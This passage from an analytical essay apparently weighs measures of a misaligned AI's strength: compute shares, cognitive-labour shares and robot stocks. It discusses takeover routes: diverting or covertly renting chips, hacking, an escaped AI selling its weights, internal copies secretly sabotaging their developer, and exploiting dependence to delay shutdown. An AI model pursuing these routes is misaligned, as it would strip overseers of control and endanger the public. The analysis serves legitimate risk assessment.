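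Counting compute by who uses it is better suited to a conflict, but a single contract can change the count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Some chips are also hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI probably can't reassign to research. Counting these chips as OpenAI's would raise its total by up to about a quarter.

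A misaligned AI could also direct chips without permission in three ways. It could misuse the chips its developer runs it on, as the agents of July 2026 did when they turned a test into an attack on Hugging Face. It could rent chips under a false name. Or it could break into other people's machines, which is getting cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But hijacking a laptop is very different from taking over a rack of AI chips, and the test gives little evidence of how hard the latter is.

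Epoch estimates who owns chips and who uses them, based on power capacity, cloud bills and company accounts. These methods would miss stolen compute, because the accounts would still list a diverted chip under its owner or customer. This gap matters most for a misaligned AI, whose share could range from no chips to every chip that runs a copy of it.

### The stock and its users

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100e were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this compute the five largest American developers used.

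| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 12 to 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 11 to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 10 to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7 to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6 to 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 4 to 5% |

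OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the chips in operation, and all five developers probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a factor of 17 in two years. Epoch estimates these figures from the data-centre capacity OpenAI disclosed, which was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the three dates. It converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI rented had the same mix of Nvidia generations as Nvidia's overall sales. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending is close to the power-based figure for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million, but about 30% higher for the end of 2024, at 506,000.

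Epoch's figures put the world's stock of compute at about 12 million H100e in the middle of 2025. Li found that arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which brings the total to about 31 million. Sales have kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs alone totaled 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

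The leading developers' share is probably rising too. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A misaligned AI inside one of these companies would then be in a company with a much larger share of the world's compute than it has today.

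### A contest between similar systems

The best argument for compute as a stand-in for army size comes from contests between AI systems of the same kind. Imagine that two players each draw random numbers, one for every unit of compute they have, and the player with the highest number wins. If the first player has c₁ units and the second has c₂, there are c₁ + c₂ numbers in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The first player's chance of winning is therefore

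p = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

A player with twice the opponent's compute wins two games in three.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found nearly this relation in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. He varied the size of the model, the length of training and the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved about 2,800 snapshots of the models during training. Each pair of snapshots trained for the same board played 1,024 games against each other, for a total of about 700 million.

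Where compute still made a difference, ten times as much training compute raised a model's rating by about 500 points. Jones notes that a model with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins about two thirds of their games, as in the random-number game, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to him.

The match is close but not exact. On the Elo scale, a lead of d points gives odds of 10^(d/400) to one. The random-number game gives odds of c₁/c₂, so it predicts 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and Jones measured 500. His slope fits a slightly different formula:

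p = c₁ᵏ / (c₁ᵏ + c₂ᵏ), with k = 500/400 = 1.25

| Advantage in compute | Chance of winning, k = 1 | Chance of winning, k = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 70% |
| 10 times | 91% | 95% |
| 100 times | 99.0% | 99.7% |

The exponent is between the 1 of Lanchester's linear law and the 2 of his square law. In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, but in the contest formula the weaker side has a chance. If one side had 500 units of compute and the other had 50,000, matching the numbers of Spaniards and opponents in the earlier examples, the smaller side would win about one contest in 100 with k = 1 and about one in 300 with k = 1.25.

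Later work found a similar relation in other games. Neumann and Gros's *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that the playing strength of AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago follows a power law in compute, with similar exponents in both games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that this agrees with Jones, because a rating is the logarithm of playing strength, so a power law in strength means that ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

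These experiments support compute share only in a narrow setting. All the players used the same algorithm, both sides started from equal positions, and the ratings rely on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Jones warns that ratings carry no information in games where that assumption fails, such as rock-paper-scissors. He also says that, as far as his own evidence goes, the agreement with the random-number game is serendipity.

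Extra compute also stops helping once both sides play perfectly. On the 9 × 9 Hex board, a single consumer graphics card trained a model to almost perfect play in under three hours, leaving little room for more compute to help. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so extra compute helps for longer in harder games. Taking control of a country is presumably much harder than Hex, but it includes easy tasks, such as guessing a weak password, where extra compute would soon stop helping.

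Jones also found that a model trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute during the game. An AI that escapes with its own weights keeps the benefit of all its training. By Jones's ratio, it could match an opponent whose model was trained with a hundredth of the compute while using about 1/225 of the opponent's chips. It would have no such advantage over its own developer, which has the same weights.

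### More work from the same chip

The contest formula assumes both sides get the same work out of a chip, but the work a chip can do is changing fast. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains how researchers measured the fall in the price of AI performance. For each score on five tests in mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting all the tokens the model used as well as the price per token. In their example, an OpenAI model released in early 2025 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched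 that score for $0.0004 a question, a drop they put at 725-fold.

An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), also found that the price of a given score is falling, but more slowly, at five- to tenfold a year for leading models. It attributed the fall to market forces, better chips and better algorithms together.

Chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine for everything else, including better models, better software and lower profit margins.

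Comparing shares of compute is still fair if both sides have the same algorithmic improvements, but not if one side is ahead. If a side with 10% of the compute has algorithms that get nine times as much from each chip, it would be about even with a side that has the other 90%.

The improvements also shrink the share of compute that a given task requires, for anyone who has them. A task that needs 1% of the world's chips this year would need about 0.04% next year if the factor of nine were all real savings in compute and the stock of chips kept growing 2.6 times a year. A fixed threshold, such as a rule that an AI with less than 1% of the world's compute is too small to be dangerous, would soon be out of date.

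This calculation probably overstates the savings. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a developer who reaches a new level of performance may charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case part of the fall in price is a fall in profit. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price falls by about 66% per quarter when a level of performance is new, but by 32% per quarter, or about fivefold a year, two years later.

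### When memory is the limit

H100-equivalents (H100e) don't account for the memory that agents need. Epoch calls H100e an imperfect proxy, and the choice of unit can change which side appears to be ahead. iXBT's article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that in mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 50% of the world's 8-bit computing power but about 73% of its capacity to serve agents. If one side held all the Blackwell chips and the other held everything else, they would have about the same number of H100e, but the first could run about 2.7 times as many agents.

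By the same calculation, one GB300 can serve as many agents as eight H200s, although its advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. A misaligned AI would care about this difference in serving capacity when choosing which chips to steal or rent, but an estimate of its force that converted its chips into H100e would miss most of it. Arithmetic matters more for training a new model, so the best unit depends on what the AI plans to do, which an outsider may not know.

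### Chips have owners

An AI that turns against its developer still runs on chips that belong to someone else, who can cut their power, whereas a soldier who changes sides takes his rifle with him. OpenAI's cloud partners own almost all of the chips it uses, which are equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI, the cloud company, the electricity supplier and the government could therefore each disconnect a misaligned AI running on them.

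The chips are also concentrated. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, roughly 5% of all those sold by the middle of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so two governments have jurisdiction over most of it. Concentration makes a shutdown easier, but it would also make an unnoticed problem more damaging, because one compromised operator controls so much compute.

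A misaligned AI's compute share may be much larger before people notice it than after. Before, it might include every chip that runs the AI. Afterwards, it might fall to whatever the AI has hidden, rented through human allies or placed beyond the reach of a hostile government. Karnofsky answers the objection that people could shut the AIs down by arguing that AIs could live on a modest amount of safe property, which assumes the smaller share would be enough. A takeover plan that needs weeks of heavy computing after discovery would also depend on the smaller share, while a plan that finishes before anyone notices would depend on the larger one.

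### An escaped AI against its developer

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, ask how an AI with few resources could win. They imagine a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars to create an AI, Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the Internet. Alice can grow faster than Alpha because it no longer pays the "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping an AI working as intended. Xu and Shulman doubt that this is enough for Alice to win, since Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times Alice's resources. The contest formula would give Alice a chance of winning between one in 101 and about one in a million.

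Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour for each H100e in 2024. At that price, an escaped AI with $100 million could rent about 5,900 H100e for a year, one 300th of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

Growth would close such a gap slowly. Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth as much. They calculate that the employee would catch up in 13 years, which requires the employee's wealth to double relative to the fund's every year. A reader, Hoagy, objected that catching up would take nearly 200 years if the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%.

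Xu and Shulman answer that the employee has more than money. Someone who knows the fund's trading strategies may carry closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%. Alice is in a stronger position still, because it consists of the weights that Alpha spent its trillion dollars to produce, and it could sell them to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice's work is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the profits and that Beta gets 10 to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, but their assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion, since $1.5 trillion leaves out the halving. Ben Pace commented that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, and Xu replied that he was unsure how this works in practice.

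The price of the weights also depends on whether investors see powerful AI coming. If they do, they will already have spent heavily on it, the market for AI will be a sizeable part of the world economy, and the weights will be worth a sizeable part of that market. If they don't, the price depends on how easily a buyer can raise the money. Either way, selling the weights would put Alice on Beta's chips, but on Beta's terms. Alice gains compute only to the extent that the copies Beta runs keep serving Alice's goals.

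In the first comment on the post, Donald Hobson wrote that the argument assumes an agent has a well-defined amount of resources, can increase it only slowly by reinvesting, and can withstand sabotage by anyone with far less. He thinks all of this is plainly false. Thieves can steal money, and assets that one party nominally controls can end up benefiting another. He suggests that an AI without nuclear weapons might still get them to land where it wants by sending one carefully written message to the people who have them.

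Kokotajlo agreed, and cited his example of the conquistadors as a natural experiment in what a few people can do against many. He added that the copy of Alice still running inside Alpha might refuse to work against the escaped copy or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. Alpha would have its own advantages, such as being able to ask a government for military strikes.

The copies inside the company are the main difficulty for compute share as well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute as an AI that had rented 5,900 H100e. If copies running on just 1% of OpenAI's chips secretly cooperated with that AI, they would add another 17,000 H100e to its side, and the ratio would fall to about 74 to one. If all the copies cooperated, all of OpenAI's compute would count on the AI's side. So the ratio depends on the goals of the copies running on each chip, which can't be determined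 from sales figures.

### Brains on the same scale

Human defenders without AI systems have a compute share of zero, just as the AI had a headcount of zero. One way to count them is to convert brains into operations per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated that matching what a brain does takes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The 31 million H100e sold by the middle of 2026 can together perform about 6 × 10²² operations per second. Adding eight billion human brains to that total gives the following shares.

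| Operations per second for one brain | All human brains | AI chips' share of all computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | About 43% |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | About 0.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | About 0.008% |

The highest share is more than 5,000 times the lowest, even though the chips are the same in every row. The estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude. If the stock of chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it will take almost ten years to grow by that much.

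Even if we knew exactly how much computation a brain performs, the chips' share of the total would depend on whose brains we count. Most of the world's eight billion people would have no part in resisting a misaligned AI, at least at first. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, the world's chips would have about 86% of the computation if we counted only ten million defenders, compared with 0.8% if we counted everyone. A government also can't reassign brainpower the way a company moves chips between jobs. For example, it can't use a million shopkeepers' brains for a cyberattack.

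### Counting, doubling and comparing

Compute is easier to count than copies or capability. Two sensible people who looked at the same company's chips would probably agree within a factor of two or three. Epoch's interval for OpenAI, combined with the two estimates of the chips in operation, gives OpenAI a share between 8 and 18%. Choosing a unit that reflects memory can shift the result by a similar factor. These errors are much smaller than the hundredfold differences between ways of counting copies. But the count fails for chips that an AI directs without permission, which matter most here.

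Under the contest formula, doubling a small compute share roughly doubles the chance of winning. A side with 1% of its opponent's compute would raise its chance from 1.0% to 2.0% by doubling its compute. Experiments support this rule, but they used board games between players running the same algorithm. None of the other measures has experimental support for a rule this simple. Better algorithms, stolen weights or a well-timed message can improve a side's chances more than doubling its compute.

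Compute gives a common scale for comparing two groups of similar AI systems if it is clear which side each system is on. A conflict between rival AI developers might come close to this case. Comparing a misaligned AI with people on this scale requires estimating how many operations a brain performs and deciding which people to include, and each choice can change the result by a factor of 100 or more.

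## Share of economically productive cognition

Estimating the brain's computing power in operations per second allows a comparison between people and chips, but the estimates can differ by a factor of thousands. Comparing the work that people and machines do avoids the need for such estimates. Economically productive cognition is mental work such as writing software, planning deliveries, diagnosing illnesses and keeping accounts, and an AI system's share is the fraction of that work it does.

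The share can mean the fraction of tasks the AI does, the fraction of spending it receives, or the fraction of output that would stop if it withdrew. These fractions can differ greatly, even within one small company.

### One company, three shares

Suppose a delivery company pays people to do ten mental tasks, such as planning routes, answering customers and keeping accounts, and each task costs $100 a day. An AI system takes over three of the ten at a hundredth of the price. The AI now does 30% of the tasks but accounts for only about 0.4% of the spending, because the company spends $700 a day on people and $3 on the AI.

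How much of a company's work would stop without the AI depends on which tasks the AI does and how quickly someone else could take them over. If it plans a delivery company's routes and nobody on the staff can still do so, the vans stay in the depot and the company loses all its income. If a former planner can come back the next morning, the company loses one day's income. If the AI only writes the newsletter, customers may not notice its absence for weeks.

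Suppose more generally that an AI does a fraction t of equally costly tasks at r times their old price. Its share of spending is then

tr / (1 − t + tr)

An AI that did 90% of a company's tasks at a hundredth of the old price would receive about 8% of the spending. If its price fell another hundredfold, its share would drop below 0.1%, but the company would depend on it as much as before.

### What the 2026 figures count

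The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which uses its model Claude to help build later versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several statistics for AI companies to publish, including how much of their research and development AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

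Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. "Leads" means level AL4 on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it can do large portions under close human direction. Claude's share would be more than 90% if the threshold were AL3, and zero if it were AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

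The share is higher for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is based on who wrote the code, although engineers often direct and review it. Some of the code also raises Claude's share without replacing work the company used to pay for, because nobody would otherwise have written it. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

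Outside Anthropic, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the coding tool Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub. However, the article's counts of 2.6 million out of 275 million commits a week give only about 1%. Either figure is closer to one AI system's share of the world's work than most published figures, which combine the products of many companies.

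Surveys of the wider economy mostly ask whether people use AI at all. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a US Census Bureau question. A firm that uses AI for one minor job counts the same in this measure as one that uses it for everything.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July about ten kinds of mental task. Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The share of work that AI does is much smaller than this share of workers. Even in software design, where AI did the most, only 10% of the workers who do that task said AI performs most or all of it. The figure was below 7%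 for each of the other nine tasks.

The U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work how many extra hours they would have needed without it, which is close to the withdrawal measure. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter said less than one hour and 31% said one to two hours. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week.

### Writing code and releasing software

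A count of tasks can overstate what AI contributes to the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools increased raw code the most, and the effect shrank at each stage toward a finished product. The share of current activity that would disappear if developers lost the tools and returned to their old output also shrinks at each stage.

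| Measure | Level after adopting all the AI tools, compared with before | Part that would disappear without them |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

Use of the software rose even less. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them. They also can't observe software that companies write for internal use, which may be where AI helps most.

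Anthropic's figures also probably overstate the gain from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a discussion of that figure on the forum LessWrong, started by Thomas Kwa of METR, one suggested explanation was that teams test more ideas because code is easier to produce, but find good ones about as often as before. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

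METR then spent 11 weeks at the company examining whether its models were improving faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks in October 2026 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If that means AI contributed 0.8 of the added 1.0, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, and withdrawing AI would slow progress by 40%. Across METR's range, the slowdown would be between 18% and 53%.

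These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

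### The scarcest step

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with weak links, steps in a process that limit the output of the whole. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In software, the weak link is often the person who reviews the AI's code. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

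The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another, and the lower it is, the more tightly the scarce step limits output. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This means that if AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI work to human work rises by only 0.25%.

A simplified process with one stage shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Output is then

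Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The table keeps H at 1 and changes A. The last column assumes that each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

| AI work | Output | Share of spending that goes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.1% |

Doubling the AI's work from the starting point raises output by 21%, and even an infinite amount would raise it by only 26%. Halving the work from the same point cuts output by 39%. At ten times the starting amount, the AI receives a thousandth of the spending, but output would still collapse if it withdrew and nobody replaced it. A side can therefore gain little from having more of an input even though its opponent would lose a great deal without it.

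The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They conclude that growth accelerates only slowly even when machines do most tasks, because the remaining tasks rely on slowly improving human labour and hold back output. But software is only one industry, and the elasticity could rise as AI gets better at reviewing its own work. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code for bugs.

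### Dependence as leverage

Switching off an AI that does much of society's mental work would be disruptive because that work would stop too. If disconnecting an AI would halt a fifth of a country's deliveries for a month, the government might wait for stronger evidence of misalignment than it would need to disconnect a chatbot. The delay would give the AI more time even if it had made no threats.

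This leverage lasts only until someone replaces the AI. If a competitor's model can do the same work by the next day, people lose one day of output if the AI withdraws. Replacement gets harder when people lose the relevant skills or no longer understand what the AI built. One Anthropic employee wrote that they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

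MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, which is a reason to expect AI's share to rise quickly. If the human total grows 4% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000%, or a 21-fold increase every year. AI that does one unit of mental work for every 100 units by people would then do 17% of the total after one year and 80% after two. These figures cover the potential work of all AI systems together. The effect on output would be much smaller for as long as some essential step still needed people.

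A rising share could also reduce human power without any conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can strike, refuse to pay or vote leaders out. If AI does the work, firms and states can more easily ignore people, and each institution that stops depending on them puts pressure on the others to follow. People might lose their influence permanently even if no AI ever tried to take it.

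The withdrawal measure describes people's loss of leverage well, since their leverage is whatever would stop if they withdrew. But weak links suggest that the loss may not be gradual. While one essential step still needs people, that step is scarce and the people who do it are in a strong position. Their leverage could grow until a machine takes over the last such step, then fall abruptly. Most workers wouldn't have this leverage, because they wouldn't be doing the scarce step.

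### Why output is a poor guide to power

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued against measuring AI's progress by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come before economic growth visibly speeds up.

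An AI used mainly inside the company that built it would add very little to GDP, even if it were very good at hacking or strategy. GDP also gives little weight to cheap essentials, because statisticians correct for changes in price but weight each product by how much people spend on it. An AI that plans a delivery company's routes would therefore count for almost nothing if it were cheap, even if the company depended on it.

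Kokotajlo's historical cases support his view. Cortés and his men did none of the Aztec empire's mental work before they conquered it, so no measure of economic participation would have predicted the conquest. Output could also grow quickly with no loss of control if people owned and directed the AI systems that produced it.

Faster work doesn't bring a proportional gain in research, either. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall AI progress would double if AI made researchers about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which Redwood Research reads as about a 40-fold speed-up. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled, which fits the lower figure better unless AI had already made Anthropic's staff 40 times as fast. Even with perfect data on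 an AI's share of the labour, a forecaster would need to settle this disagreement to know how much faster the AI's side could develop better technology.

### Two cases

An AI could do 30% of the world's software work and control no weapons. If it stopped working, most existing programs would keep running for a while, and the first effects would be fewer new versions and slower repairs. In the simplified formula, removing 30% of the AI's side of the work cuts output by 20%. That would be a serious disruption, but companies could replace the AI with other AI systems or people, and it would lose its access.

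The AI's position could matter far more than its 30% share. Of two AIs that do the same share of the world's software work, one that writes the updates for a widely used operating system could hide a flaw in millions of computers, while one that writes thousands of apps nobody installs would reach almost no one. A better measure of this danger would count the machines that install the AI's code without anyone checking it closely.

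A small state that does 1% of the world's mental work but has nuclear weapons could deter an invasion by a country that does 50%. The larger country's better industry and science wouldn't protect it from a missile already built and ready to launch. But the small state's arsenal wouldn't allow it to run other countries' economies, and it couldn't replace their software or research if they stopped trading with it.

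The software AI's percentage is 30 times the state's, but the AI's is a share of software work and the state's is a share of all mental work. If software were 5% of all mental work, the AI would do 1.5% of the total, only slightly more than the state. The state would clearly be stronger in a military confrontation lasting an hour. Over ten years, the AI could gain more influence if its users kept relying on it and nobody discovered its aims. What each side can threaten depends on weapons and access, which a share of cognition doesn't measure.

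### Counting a share and doubling it

Spending is the easiest share to count because payments leave records, but it understates an AI that does essential work cheaply. A share of tasks depends on how the work is divided into tasks and how much help from the AI counts as doing one. In its January 2026 report on jobs, Anthropic weighted each task by its importance in the occupation and by Claude's success rate. This is more informative than treating all tasks alike, but it requires more choices about how to measure. The withdrawal share is closest to what matters in a conflict, but nobody can observe it directly without switching the AI off. Short outages could give some evidence, although people who expect a service to return in an hour will behave differently from people who have lost it for good.

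Doubling the amount of AI work raises output substantially only when the AI does the scarce step. In the simplified formula, going from a tenth of the starting amount to a fifth doubles output, while going from ten times to twenty times adds almost nothing. The first doubling can give an AI much more influence over its users, but even the second may leave it with spare capacity for work that doesn't depend on people, such as searching for flaws in software.

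Measuring mental work puts people and machines on a common scale, which neither headcount nor compute does well. Work that would take an accountant an hour counts as an hour, whoever or whatever does it. But the scale doesn't measure which side the work supports. The 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude does helps the company as long as Claude does what Anthropic intends, but it would count against the company if Claude turned out to be misaligned. Adding up all AI work would combine systems that come from competing companies and may share no goal, and people with their own aims direct most of that work.

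## Control of physical machines

Mental work changes the physical world only through people's hands or through actuators, the machines that turn commands into physical effects. Unlike a soldier, an AI system has no hands, so the number of machines it commands may look like the closest match to the size of an army.

### Running, reaching and building machines

An AI controls some machines because somebody deliberately connected it to them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an Epoch AI report, describes how the robot maker Figure connects its humanoid robots to OpenAI's models, which help the robots track their progress through a task. The owner knows about such a connection and can cut it.

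An AI could command other machines through a network, by breaking in or by misusing a login. Nobody knows how many, and the AI could make each machine do only what it can already do. Most industrial robots repeat a script, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An AI that seized a welding arm could stop the production line or wreck a car, but it couldn't send the arm anywhere else.

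The AI would have to build any further machines, or get people to build them. That takes factories, parts and months of work, and it is harder to hide than a break-in.

An AI also needs different machines to do harm than to keep running without people. A few thousand drones can kill people, but keeping chips running takes machines that generate electricity, pump cooling water, replace failed parts and repair one another.

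### The world's robots and drones

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the forecast for 2029 is 806,000 installations.

Humanoid robots are far rarer. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids of all kinds.

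Part of the gap comes from definitions. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the federation leaves out consumer and military humanoids. The federation also counts only humanoids that operate autonomously, although according to its press release many still need a person to operate them remotely. Many buyers in 2025 were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI models, and carmakers were testing a handful per plant. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026.

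| Machine | Number | Main use today |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in operation | Repeating a script in a factory |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Moving goods, guiding visitors, cleaning floors |
| Humanoids | 7,000 sold or 16,000 made in 2025 | Research and trials |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 made in 2025 | Inspection and security |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million made in 2025 | Mostly vacuuming homes |
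| Drones | 16 million made in 2025 | Filming, inspection and war |

Two thirds of the new robots that Denain and Rivière count worldwide for 2025 are wheeled, and most of those are vacuum cleaners.

### What robots can do without a person

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots could move around on their own far better than they could handle objects. Thousands of driverless lorries haul ore in mines, and drones inspect boilers and cooling towers where people can't safely go. Small positioning errors rarely matter when a robot crosses a room, but a robot that reaches for a glass can't be 10 centimetres off.

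Robots handle objects reliably where engineers can design the surroundings for them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks varied items from shelves at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, but most have limited autonomy.

Repair work is much harder. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. The closest were a system that inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each, and humanoids at the battery maker CATL, which claims 99% reliability with flexible cables. In furniture assembly, one robot held the planks in place while a person drove all the screws. Today's machines could therefore inspect much of a power station or data centre, but they couldn't maintain it.

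Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot that runs 20 hours a day works two and a half times as long as a person on an eight-hour shift, so it does 83% of the person's daily work if it is three times slower and 25% if it is ten times slower. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as a bigger obstacle than speed. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it trained for in a place it trained in, and few test it with new objects or in new places.

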